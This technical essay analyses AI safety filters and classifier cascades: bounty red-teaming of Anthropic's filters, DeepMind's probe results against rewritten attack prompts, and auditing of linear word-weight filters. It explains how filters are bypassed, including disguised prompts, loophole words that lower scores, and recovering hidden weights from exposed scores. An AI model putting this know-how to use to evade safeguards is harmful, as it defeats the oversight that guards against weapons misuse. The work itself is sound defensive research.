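Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get past the filter and made about 198,000 attempts. They were offered a bounty of up to $35,000 for one strategy that would get detailed answers to all eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models graded each answer against a list of key details. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards, and an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

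The red-teamers found one such vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. No attack succeeded on all eight questions, so this one must have worked on six or seven. Cunningham and colleagues had tested three earlier systems in a similar way:

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 |
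| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Linear probe, then a fine-tuned model | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The intervals, which aren't from the paper, assume that vulnerabilities turn up independently of each other.

The system with the probe has the lowest rate, but one vulnerability is too few to show that it is the most robust. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would find one or none about 12% of the time.

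The tests also differed in which Claude models the systems guarded. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers sample questions with their grading criteria, and changed the bounties to reward universal attacks more. The rate per thousand attempts also falls when people submit more careless attempts, even if the filter is no better. Cunningham and colleagues partly corrected for this by counting only people who had more than 5% of their queries refused.

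An unclaimed bounty also does not prove that no universal jailbreak exists. Participants in the bounty programme found none for the third system in the table, but experts outside it did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its testers have found vulnerabilities in every system they tested, though the effort required differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. It therefore makes more sense to ask how much effort it takes to get past a filter than whether anyone can.

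The count also depends on what the tester accepts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable shortly after its launch and that Anthropic said the jailbreak wasn't real. Defining a jailbreak in advance, as was done for the eight questions, prevents such arguments.

### Google DeepMind's less encouraging result

Kramár and colleagues write that their probe techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". They tested this by having Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite prompts about cyberattacks to disguise their purpose. Another model checked that the rewritten prompts still drew harmful answers.

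| Classifier | Missed, published jailbreaks | Missed, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Rolling attention probe, highest window | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 10.6% | 33.9% |

The rolling attention probe missed fewer of the published jailbreaks than Flash, but it missed twice as many of the rewritten prompts. A developer who ran only the static test would have concluded that the probe was better. Part of Flash's lead on the rewritten prompts may come from a looser threshold, since it also flagged 14% of harmless short questions about security, compared with 7% for the probe. The moving-average linear probe did best on the rewritten prompts, but it also flagged three quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

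Even this test is milder than a determined attack would be, because each rewritten prompt was a single attempt. But Kramár and colleagues had first tried a version that used feedback to improve its attempts, and it did not do significantly better.

This seems inconsistent with Anthropic's single vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The stricter definition of success doesn't explain much of the difference. If each attempt had a 42.5% chance of success, an attacker with one try per question would succeed on at least six of eight questions about 7% of the time. With five independent tries per question, the chance would rise to 99%.

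A better explanation is that Anthropic's red-teamers had to get past a probe, a fine-tuned language model and Claude's own training to refuse, and the filters read both prompts and answers. Kramár and colleagues tested each probe by itself, on prompts only, using activations from one layer. So the two results are compatible, and Anthropic's doesn't show that a linear filter alone can stop attackers.

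A strict filter for cyberattacks blocks many more harmless requests than one for nerve agents, because programmers often ask about security flaws, while ordinary users rarely ask about nerve agents. Anthropic's cyber filters for Fable 5 use the same combination of a probe and a language model, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably harmless. In a public bounty with about 100,000 attempts on a similar set of filters, nobody found a universal jailbreak, but two people found jailbreaks for single tasks. Anthropic notes that some real attackers could automate their attacks through its programming interface or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, which participants couldn't do.

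### Why reading the whole exchange helped

In the table of Anthropic's systems, the rate of vulnerabilities fell by more than half when a single exchange classifier replaced separate filters for prompts and answers. Harmful content hidden in a prompt often becomes recognisable once the model starts to answer. A disguised answer is also easier to recognise next to the prompt that set up the disguise.

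The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. If the two systems were equally hard to break, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur by chance about one time in four. A larger language model was also reading the answers in that comparison, which may account for some of the gain. All three later systems read whole exchanges, and together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the separate filters. Chance alone would produce that result less than one time in 20, but the later systems also had other improvements.

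A word-count classifier would benefit much less from seeing both sides. Suppose a developer gives it the word counts of the prompt, p, and of the answer, a, with separate weights u and v:

z = u·p + v·a + b

If the answer changes from a to a′, the score changes by v·(a′ − a) regardless of the prompt. The prompt can raise or lower the total score, but it can't change how much each word in the answer counts, which is a serious limitation when the prompt gives the words a different meaning.

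The developer could add a feature for every pair of a prompt word and an answer word. One of the SVMs that Majhi and colleagues trained has 15,000 terms, which would make 225 million pairs, and most of them would occur too rarely in training to get a reliable weight. A linear probe avoids this problem because its features come from a network that has already processed the prompt, so the same word in an answer produces different activations after different prompts.

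Word-count classifiers can learn to catch a known disguise, as they did in the disguised-spelling test, but only after the developer has collected examples of it. Fable's filters seem to respond to more than vocabulary. 10a Labs, a company that spent about 20 hours trying to get past them, reported that they detected both risky keywords and the broader pattern of an attack once enough of its pieces had appeared together.

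Anthropic points out that professional security testers do much the same things as criminals, and that the difference is who is doing the work and with whose permission. No classifier, linear or deep, can establish that from the conversation alone.

A filter can be useful even when people get past it, because disguising a request tends to make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that had worked against older filters. A weaker filter would probably require less disguise, so attackers would get better answers.

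Nobody seems to have published live red-teaming of a filter based only on word counts on a leading model. Such a filter would probably do badly without other defences, but how badly is unknown. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe by itself, they used only stored attacks, so there is no comparable live result for a linear probe either.

### The dilemma of openness

Anyone who has the weights of a word-count filter can compute its score for any text on their own computer. This lets an auditor test millions of texts without the developer's help. It also lets an attacker test wordings privately until one passes, so the operator gets no warning from failed attempts.

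Publishing a probe's weights would help neither of them to compute scores unless they also had the guarded model.

Keeping the weights secret protects a filter only for a while, because people learn how it behaves by using it. Linear filters are especially exposed if users can see their scores. Each score gives one equation in the unknown weights, so 101 suitable texts would be enough to work out a filter with 100 terms and a constant. Operators can give away much less by showing only whether the filter blocked a request, but an attacker who doesn't know the weights can still get past the filter by finding one approach that works.

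Secrecy can nevertheless benefit ordinary users, because a filter that people can't see is harder to get around and so can block fewer harmless requests. When Fable 5 came out, one of its filters limited help with building advanced AI models without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). The company soon apologised and made the filter visible, but warned that users might see more false alarms. Leodex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* quotes the company's explanation that invisible safeguards can be aimed more narrowly. However, users who don't know that a filter has acted can't report its mistakes, and an outside auditor can't count them.

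A developer can publish some information about its filters at little risk. Anthropic, for example, lists in detail which cybersecurity tasks Fable's filters are meant to block and which they should allow. An outsider can check the filters' decisions against that list, and an attacker learns little from it about how to get past the filters.

### Ways around the dilemma

One option is to give auditors confidential access. The UK AI Security Institute says that its biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, and that its work with developers has led to fixes. Anthropic has also promised US government testers early access to its safeguards. But everyone else has to trust the testers' conclusions because they can't repeat the work.

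Another option is to retrain the filter whenever someone finds a way past it. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. By the end of the month, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, although it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Later updates can sometimes reduce such side effects. An update to Fable's biology filters led the system to pass about 85% fewer biology-related requests to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

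A linear classifier takes only minutes to retrain, but training is probably a small part of responding to a new attack. The developer also has to learn about the attack, collect examples and check the new filter for false alarms. If the attack uses ordinary words, a word-count classifier can block it only by counting those words as evidence of harm, and it will then flag more of the harmless texts that contain them. Weekly retraining kept up with the recycled jailbreaks of 2023, but an attacker who adapts will test new attacks against each version of the filter.

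An operator can also combine several filters. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 1% get past both. If they miss the same attacks, the second filter adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a fine-tuned classifier's scores than two fine-tuned classifiers' scores did with each other. Mixing different kinds of filter therefore seems to help.

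The operator could publish a filter based on word counts and run a second, deeper filter in secret behind it. Attackers who used the published weights to get past the first filter would still have to get past the second. But the secret filter would classify the hardest cases, and an auditor who had seen only the published one would know nothing about how it classifies them.

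## Putting a cheap classifier in front of an expensive one

In a cascade, a classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and sends only some of them to one that needs more. A linear classifier that isn't good enough to be the only filter may still work as the first stage, because the second stage can correct some of its mistakes.

### The two-threshold rule

The operator sets two thresholds on the first classifier's score. The filter passes exchanges that score below the lower threshold, blocks those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to the second classifier.

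If the stages cost c₁ and c₂ per exchange, and the first stage escalates a share e of the traffic, the expected cost is

cost = c₁ + e × c₂

because every exchange goes through the first stage. Of the harmful exchanges, suppose the first stage passes a share p, blocks a share b and escalates a share u. If the second stage catches a share r of the harmful exchanges it receives, then

recall = b + u × r, which is at most 1 − p

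Even a perfect second stage can't catch harmful outputs that the first stage let through or restore harmless ones that it mistakenly blocked.

Take a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, with these invented results:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| First stage passes | 10 | 940,000 |
| First stage blocks | 30 | 1,000 |
| First stage escalates | 60 | 59,000 |
| Second stage blocks, of those escalated | 57 | 590 |

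The cascade catches 87 harmful exchanges and blocks 1,590 harmless ones. A better second stage could raise the number of harmful exchanges caught to 90 at most. At the earlier estimates of $0.19 per million for the word-count SVM and $13.54 for Gemma-2B, the cascade costs about $0.99 per million (0.19 + 0.059 × 13.54).

If the operator removes the upper threshold, the first stage escalates everything it would have blocked. Because harm is rare, this adds only about one cent to the cost. If the second stage is as accurate on these cases as on the others, false alarms fall from 1,590 to 600, and the cascade catches one or two fewer harmful exchanges.

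A cascade can even do better than its second stage alone, because the first stage can screen out harmless exchanges that the second would flag. If the second stage in this example flagged 1% of all harmless exchanges, running it on everything would cause 10,000 false alarms. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues saw a small improvement when they put classifiers that use less compute in front of their strongest one. They think the two stages made different errors, so the first screened out more false alarms than real attacks. They warn that the improvement may not hold against attackers, who need only find prompts that reliably score low on the weaker classifier.

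### Anthropic's cascade

Anthropic's cascade has no upper threshold. Cunningham and colleagues tried it on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic in a shadow deployment, which normally means that a filter scores exchanges without acting on them. The linear probe monitored every exchange and escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for an escalated exchange was

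z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

The final score is a weighted average of the probe's score and the classifier's, so the first stage's score still counts after the second stage runs. For example, if the probe gives an exchange a score of 4 and the classifier gives it −2, the final score is 1.3. On stored attacks, a weighted average of this kind let through far fewer than either classifier did alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weight on the same test data, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but equal weights did nearly as well.

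The cascade flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its filters in 2025. But they also report 0.038% for the single exchange classifier and 0.036% for an earlier cascade, so the new system refuses somewhat more than either.

Its main advantage is cost. It needs about a fortieth of the single exchange classifier's computation and an eighth of the earlier cascade's. The cost formula accounts for the second figure. The earlier cascade's first stage was a small language model that cost about a third as much as the second stage and escalated roughly 10% of traffic:

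c₂/3 + 0.10 × c₂ ≈ 0.43 × c₂

The probe uses almost no compute, so the new cascade needs about 0.055 × c₂, roughly an eighth of the previous figure. Even if the probe had escalated 10% of traffic, compute would have fallen by a factor of more than four.

A factor of three in the 40-fold saving comes from a newer second-stage classifier with a more efficient setup, not from the cascade.

### Google DeepMind's cascade

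Kramár and colleagues use both thresholds. Their rolling attention probe, which isn't linear, classifies the prompts it scores very low or very high, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest.

The method for choosing the two thresholds starts by sending every validation prompt to Flash. It then reassigns prompts to the probe, working inward from the highest and lowest probe scores and always taking the step that adds the least error per Flash call avoided. Some steps reduce the error because the probe is right about some prompts that Flash gets wrong, so the cascade can have a lower error than Flash alone. The two thresholds can also lie at different distances from the probe's usual threshold, which helps when false alarms and misses are not equally harmful.

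An operator could finely adjust the cost by switching at random between two pairs of thresholds. Kramár and colleagues advise caution because an attacker could resubmit a prompt until it got the more favourable pair.

When the cascade sent about 8% of cases to Flash, its weighted error was lower than Flash's 2.04% or the probe's 2.64%. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The two results probably come from different thresholds, because sending 8% of prompts to Flash should cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them, unless the escalated prompts are unusually short. A fiftieth of the cost would mean sending about 2%. The main text gives the 8% figure for the first cascade, but an appendix gives about 3%.

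The saving is large, but the gain in accuracy is less certain because most of the error intervals overlap and Kramár and colleagues chose the best cascade by its results on the test data. They describe putting probes into production, but not the cascade.

### When the first stage is confidently wrong

Majhi and colleagues built a three-stage pipeline called GuardChain. It first checks prompts against a list of fixed text patterns, such as phrases typical of prompt injections. LightGBM then scores the remaining prompts, and any that it gives a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65 go to Mamba.

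On the unseen sources, adding Mamba raised F1 only from 0.435 to 0.573. Recall rose from 28% to 40%, while false alarms rose from 3 to 7 of the 100 harmless prompts. The pipeline sent a fifth of the prompts, about 669, to Mamba, which fixed 397 misses. So at most 272 of the 1,910 attacks that still got through could have reached Mamba. LightGBM must have let through the other 1,638 or more without sending them to Mamba. Those are at least 51% of all the attacks, so even a perfect final stage would have left recall below 49%.

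The savings were also smaller than reported. Majhi and colleagues estimate that the pipeline costs $3.58 per million requests, compared with $6.80 for running Mamba on everything. But they leave out the cost of running LightGBM on the prompts it escalates, which brings the total to about $4.15. The pipeline is also slower than Mamba alone, taking 43 milliseconds per request instead of 24, because LightGBM takes twice as long as Mamba.

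Sending a wider band of scores to the second model catches more of the attacks the first one misses, but takes more compute. Majhi and colleagues tested this on prompts with disguised spelling, using a word-based linear SVM in front of Mamba. The SVM was apparently trained only on normal text.

| Band around 0.5 | Share escalated | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.05 | 6.1% | 0.492 |
| ±0.15 | 19.3% | 0.590 |
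| ±0.25 | 35.9% | 0.717 |
| ±0.35 | 54.6% | 0.825 |

Mamba alone scored 0.927. With the widest band, the operator would still run Mamba on more than half of the prompts and get a clearly worse filter.

Training a separate model to choose which prompts to escalate didn't solve the problem either. On familiar prompts, this router escalated only 1.1% and reached an F1 of 0.980, compared with 0.971 for a fixed band. On disguised prompts, its F1 was 0.314, below the fixed band's 0.387. The router had learned from familiar text not to escalate prompts that LightGBM scored confidently, but those scores were often wrong on disguised text.

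### Why an extra stage made GuardChain worse

On familiar prompts, the full pipeline had an F1 of 0.911, well below the 0.968 that its second stage, LightGBM, scored alone. The text patterns almost certainly caused the drop, since LightGBM with the patterns scored 0.909, while a cascade of LightGBM and Mamba, apparently without the patterns, scored 0.971.

The patterns decided 1,051 of the 5,924 prompts before LightGBM could score them. Majhi and colleagues present this as a speed gain and don't explain the lower F1. If the pipeline blocked all 1,051, at least about 400 of them must have been harmless to lower F1 that much, or about 15% of the harmless prompts in the test. Mamba couldn't have corrected these errors because the pipeline never escalated those prompts to it.

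The results on disguised prompts fit this explanation. Altered spelling keeps fixed patterns from matching, so the patterns decided only about 4.5% of those prompts, and the pipeline scored just 0.006 below LightGBM alone.

### Escalating what is flagged or what is uncertain

Anthropic's cascade escalates whatever the probe flags, so the second stage can correct a false alarm even when the probe was confident, but it can't correct a miss because unflagged content never reaches it. The operator mainly guards against misses by setting a low first threshold, which is practical because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. For its earlier cascade, Anthropic chose a threshold that escalated the vast majority of its stored red-team attacks.

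Google DeepMind's cascade and GuardChain both escalate uncertain cases. This can correct both misses and false alarms, but only those with scores near the decision boundary. GuardChain made confident errors of both kinds, on different tests, and escalating to Mamba could not fix them.

The band also has to suit the classifier's threshold. For toxicity, LightGBM's tuned threshold was 0.15. A band of 0.15 on either side reaches down to zero, so hardly any text can score low enough to avoid escalation. Majhi and colleagues report that the pipeline escalated 99.5% of the toxicity texts.

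Another objection to escalating by uncertainty, raised in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026), is that the larger model may be no better than the probe on cases where the probe is uncertain. The extra call then wastes computation, and replacing the probe's score can make the result worse. The paper also criticises methods that escalate a fixed number of cases from each batch, because a live filter has to handle inputs as they arrive. Its own method guarantees either a limit on the share escalated or a level of safety performance. Such guarantees usually hold only if future traffic resembles the data used to set the thresholds, and attackers have a strong incentive to send inputs that differ from that data.

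A cascade saves little computation if the first stage often has low confidence. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) puts a 147-million-parameter encoder in front of an 8-billion-parameter guard model. On the PolyGuard test set, with 95% confidence required from the encoder, the cascade escalated 43% of prompts and 35% of answers, and its F1 was 77.4% on prompts and 65.0% on answers. Requiring 99% confidence raised F1 to 81.1% and 70.2% but sent about 60% of the texts to the guard model. Ordinary traffic probably contains fewer hard cases than a safety benchmark, so the share escalated would likely be lower in use.

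OpenAI gives its first stage an easier task, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast classifier checks only whether the content is about biology, and if it is, a second classifier that needs more computation checks it for harm. A word-count classifier could suit the first stage, since such classifiers come closest to matching deep networks when they sort text by topic. A biology teacher's harmless question would also go to the second stage, but that would take only a little extra computation. An attacker who disguised the topic could avoid the second stage.

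### How much the linear stage decides

In all three systems, the low-compute stages handle most cases on their own, but only Anthropic's is linear. The SVM in the last two rows is the linear alternative that Majhi and colleagues tested with Mamba.

| Cascade | Cheap stage | Tested on | Cases the cheap stage handles alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Linear probe | Real traffic | About 94.5%, all passed |
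| Google DeepMind | Attention probe | Test prompts | About 92%, passed or blocked |
| GuardChain | Text patterns and LightGBM | Familiar prompts | 98%, passed or blocked |
| GuardChain | Text patterns and LightGBM | Unseen sources | 80%, passed or blocked |
| SVM with Mamba | Linear SVM | Familiar prompts | Over 92%, passed or blocked |
| SVM with Mamba | Linear SVM | Disguised prompts | 81%, passed or blocked |

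Out of a million exchanges, Anthropic's linear probe passes about 945,000 by itself and refuses none. The system scores the other 55,000 by combining the probe's output with a language model's, and it refuses about 500 of them. Someone who wants to know why the system refused a request therefore has to examine the language model as well as the probe.

The 94.5% pass rate is weak evidence that the probe is good. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so if a first stage passed 94.5% of exchanges at random, almost everything it passed would be harmless too. It would also pass 94.5% of the attacks. The more important number is how many of the 945,000 passed exchanges are harmful, which is hard to measure on real traffic. If 100 exchanges in a million were harmful and the probe passed ten of them, a reviewer would have to read about 95,000 passed exchanges, on average, to find one.

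## Reading a linear filter: what its weights show and what they hide

An auditor can examine the filter itself instead of reading 95,000 exchanges to find one miss. For a linear classifier on word counts, much of this work is exact arithmetic and needs no test data. But a weight shows only how a word affects the filter's score, not whether the word has anything to do with harm.

### Contributions and smallest changes

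A linear score is a sum, so each word's contribution is its weight multiplied by the value of its feature. These are the contributions in the toy filter from the start:

| Prompt | "bomb" | "recipe" | "bath" | Constant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bomb recipe" | +2.1 | +0.4 | 0 | −1.0 | +1.5 |
| "Bath bomb recipe" | +2.1 | +0.4 | −1.8 | −1.0 | −0.3 |

An auditor can also calculate the smallest change that would reverse a decision. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, give a simple method for classifiers whose features are all yes or no. For a blocked text, a word's importance is how far the score would fall if someone deleted the word or, if it was absent, added it. This equals the word's weight if the text contains it, and minus its weight if it doesn't. The auditor deletes or adds words, most important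 first, until the score drops below zero.

For "bomb recipe", the importances are 2.1 for deleting "bomb", 1.8 for adding "bath" and 0.4 for deleting "recipe". The score is 1.5, so either of the first two changes is enough to get the text past the filter. Adding "bath" is the loophole described earlier, which lets through real bomb requests that mention a bath, and the auditor can find it without testing any texts. In a real filter, an auditor looking for such loopholes would first check the words with the largest negative weights.

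The same ranking gives the smallest set of facts about a text that guarantees the filter's decision, whatever else the text contains. In the toy filter, a text that contains "bomb" but not "bath" scores at least 1.1, so it is always blocked. Knowing only that the text contains "bomb" isn't enough, because "bath" could still bring the score down to −0.7. The filter therefore blocks "bomb recipe" because it contains "bomb" and not "bath", and the word "recipe" doesn't affect the decision.

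In a real filter, one edit usually changes several features. Deleting "bomb" from a text also removes the phrase "bath bomb", and with TF-IDF it raises the share of every remaining word. The auditor can still compute the exact effect of any edit by rescoring the text, which takes milliseconds, but the edit ranked first by weight may no longer be the best one.

### The same questions for a deep network

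Barceló and colleagues proved how hard these questions are for different kinds of classifier. They again assume yes-or-no features.

| Question | Linear classifier | Single decision tree | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Does this set of facts settle the decision? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
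| What is the smallest set that settles it? | Polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many of the possible texts with these words would the filter block? | #P-complete | Polynomial | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features. No known method for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems avoids exponential growth in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. They believe the problems in the other two classes are even harder.

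Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing three or fewer of 20,000 features can reverse a decision. For a linear filter, a computer can answer this by sorting 20,000 numbers. Checking every combination on a network means running it about 1.3 trillion times. At 24 milliseconds per run, which Majhi and colleagues measured for the small network Mamba, this would take about a thousand years.

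In practice nobody searches that way. Attackers often find short changes that get past deep filters, and auditors can use the same methods. Auditors usually can't prove that no such change exists for a deep filter, but with a linear filter they can prove it for every text in a test set within a few hours.

These are worst-case results, so a particular network may be easier to analyse. Barceló and colleagues also don't claim that their measure captures everything people mean by "interpretable"; a computer can quickly produce an answer that nobody understands.

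### Questions that are hard even for linear filters

The last row of the table is an exception to the linear filter's advantage. In the toy filter, a text that contains "bomb" can have four combinations of the other two words, and the filter blocks two of them. With 20,000 features, counting the blocked combinations exactly is as hard for a linear filter as for a network. But a computer can approximate the count efficiently for a linear filter, and probably not for networks in general. The count is of limited use anyway because it treats every combination of words as equally likely, so an auditor would learn more by running the filter on real texts that contain the word.

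A word can also have a nonzero weight and never affect a decision. The toy filter blocks only "bomb" and "bomb recipe" out of the eight possible combinations of its three words. The word "recipe" has a weight of +0.4, but adding it never moves a text across the threshold. If the operator lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4, "recipe" begins to matter, because the filter then blocks "bath bomb recipe" but still passes "bath bomb".

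Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) proved in *Additive Models Explained* that checking for such redundant features is coNP-complete for additive models whose features can each take only a few values. An additive model sums a separate function of each feature. If every feature is yes or no, each function has only two values, so the additive model is linear and the result also applies to word filters.

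They also found that explaining a decision is harder than explaining a score. Shapley values, a common way to divide a result among features, average the effect of adding a feature over every order in which the features could be added. A computer can calculate them quickly for an additive model's score. For its yes-or-no decision, the problem is #P-complete, although it becomes manageable if the developer rounds the weights. An operator can therefore tell a user exactly how much each word added to the score, but calculating how much each word contributed to the decision to block is much harder.

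Replacing the linear filter with a tree ensemble, such as LightGBM, loses most of these advantages. Bassan and colleagues report that computing explanations for tree ensembles is generally at least NP-hard.

### Topic words in abuse datasets

Researchers have found faults in moderation classifiers by inspecting individual words. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) studied six collections of abusive posts. One of the most widely used was Waseem and Hovy's set of 16,165 tweets, 35% of them abusive. Waseem and Hovy had searched Twitter for terms that often occur with abuse, which brought in many tweets about whether women should commentate on football.

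Wiegand and colleagues ranked the words by pointwise mutual information,

PMI(word) = log (share of tweets with the word that are abusive / share of all tweets that are abusive)

The top ten included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport". In another Twitter collection, closer to a random sample, the top ten were all insults, slurs or swear words.

They then trained a classifier on the Waseem and Hovy tweets and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% of the 500 were abusive, so at least 325 flags were false alarms. Some of the classifier's apparent ability to detect subtle sexism had come from detecting sport. Removing 25 topic words, 0.2% of the vocabulary, lowered its F1 on the original collection from 80.5% to 74.7%.

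This classifier was linear, though that isn't obvious from its design. It was fastText, which averages word vectors before a final linear layer. Zolotov and Kung (2017), in *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier*, proved that the final layer is unnecessary, because an equivalent classifier can build its effect into the word vectors. If a text has N words with vectors xᵢ, and B is the matrix of the final layer, then

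z = B × (1/N) Σ xᵢ = (1/N) Σ (B × xᵢ)

Each B × xᵢ depends on only one word. With two classes, it reduces to a single number per word, so anyone with the trained model could have looked up the weight of "football".

Wiegand and colleagues found the topic words by counting them in the data rather than by reading a filter's weights, and counting works just as well for a deep classifier. The weights would have been more useful to someone who had the filter but not its training data, as an outside auditor often might.

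The same collection had another fault. One account had written 99% of the racist tweets, and two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist ones, so a classifier could do well by learning how those people write. Neither method would easily have exposed this, because their style is probably spread over many ordinary words with small weights, and no single entry in a word list would look suspicious. Wiegand and colleagues found the fault by looking at the user names.

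### Identity terms

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) found that deep toxicity classifiers trained on 127,820 Wikipedia comments gave very high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The classifiers were convolutional networks, so they had no list of word weights to read.

Dixon and colleagues traced the fault to the training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about 10% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, then roughly 60% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. The networks could in principle have learned to distinguish an insult from a self-description, but the training data contained too few harmless examples to make that necessary.

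To measure the problem, the researchers put identity terms into template sentences to produce 77,000 test examples, half of them toxic. They then added 4,620 harmless texts from Wikipedia articles to the training data, chosen to correct the worst imbalances among the terms. This raised the average AUC on the template sentences from 0.952 to 0.960, while adding the same number of random texts lowered it to 0.946. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed.

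Dixon and colleagues diagnosed and reduced the fault without a readable model, which weakens the case for linear filters. But their template test needed a list of words to try, and they started with 51 hand-picked identity terms. Such a list would naturally include "gay", but few people would think to add "announcer". Reading a linear filter's heaviest weights can turn up words that nobody suspected, which the auditor can then test in template sentences.

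### A heavy weight on an uninformative word

An auditor can't infer from a word's large weight that the word was associated with harm in the training data. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) raised this problem in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* for brain researchers, who were reading classifier weights as maps of where a mental process takes place.

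Their simplest example has two measurements:

x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

Here s is the signal the researcher wants, and d is an unrelated disturbance, such as a heartbeat. Since x₁ − x₂ = s, the best linear classifier subtracts the second measurement from the first, with weights (1, −1). The second measurement contains no information about the signal but gets as large a weight as the first. Statisticians call such a measurement a suppressor variable.

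The toy filter may contain one too. Suppose x₁ counts mentions of "bomb", which include both real bombs (s) and bath bombs (d), and x₂ counts mentions of "bath". For simplicity, suppose also that baths come up only with bath bombs, and just as often in harmful texts as in harmless ones. Then "bath" doesn't help predict harm by itself, and it gets a negative weight only because it cancels the bath-bomb mentions in x₁.

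Even the sign of a weight can mislead. In a second example, the two classes differ on x₁ and have the same average on x₂, but the noise in the two measurements is correlated. The best weights are both positive, and x₂ gets twice the weight of x₁ even though it is uninformative on its own. The classifier is right to use x₂, because using both measurements raises the correlation between the score and the true class from 0.83 to 0.92.

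Haufe and colleagues give a formula that recovers what they call the activation pattern, which shows how strongly the extracted signal appears in each feature. For a classifier with one score,

a = Σₓ w / Var(z)

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the features, w the weights and z the score. Each entry is the covariance between one feature and the score, divided by the variance of the score. In the first example,

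Σₓ w = (Var(s) + Var(d) − Var(d), Var(d) − Var(d)) = (Var(s), 0)

so the pattern is (1, 0), and the suppressor drops out. It drops out in the second example as well.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) examined two popular alternatives that measure a feature's importance by how much performance drops when its values are removed or shuffled. Both gave some importance to a suppressor, because the classifier performs worse without it.

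An auditor can compute the pattern for 20,000 words in one pass through a collection of texts, but a different collection may give a different pattern. Reading the weights requires no texts. The weights and the pattern agree only if the features are uncorrelated, which words in real texts never are.

An auditor can use the weight of "bath" to tell how adding the word to a text changes its score, regardless of how the word got that weight. This applies to suppressors too, and an attacker can use them as easily as any other word. The pattern is a better guide to which words tend to appear in high-scoring texts.

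The distinction matters most for sensitive words. If a filter puts a heavy weight on "Muslim", it may have learned to associate the word with harm, or it may be correcting for other words that often appear with it. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, make this point about hiring models that put weight on race or sex. The weight alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so an auditor should also test the filter on template sentences like Dixon's.

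### Twenty thousand weights, or thirteen lists of them

Words that always occur together cause another problem. Suppose "ammonium" always appears with "nitrate", and the pair should add 3 to the score. Weights of 3 and 0, 1.5 and 1.5, or 5 and −2 all give the same score when both words are present. The usual penalty on squared weights favors the even split, so each word's weight can show only half the importance of a dangerous phrase. If the filter also has a feature for the two-word phrase, the weight may be split three ways. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights treats the first two options equally, so which word gets the weight may be arbitrary.

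Weights on character sequences are harder to interpret than weights on words. A weight on "omb" applies to "bomb", but also to "tomb", "comb" and "combine". When fastText uses two-word phrases, unrelated phrases can also share a weight, because it saves memory by assigning the phrases to 10 million slots with a fixed formula (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016, *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*).

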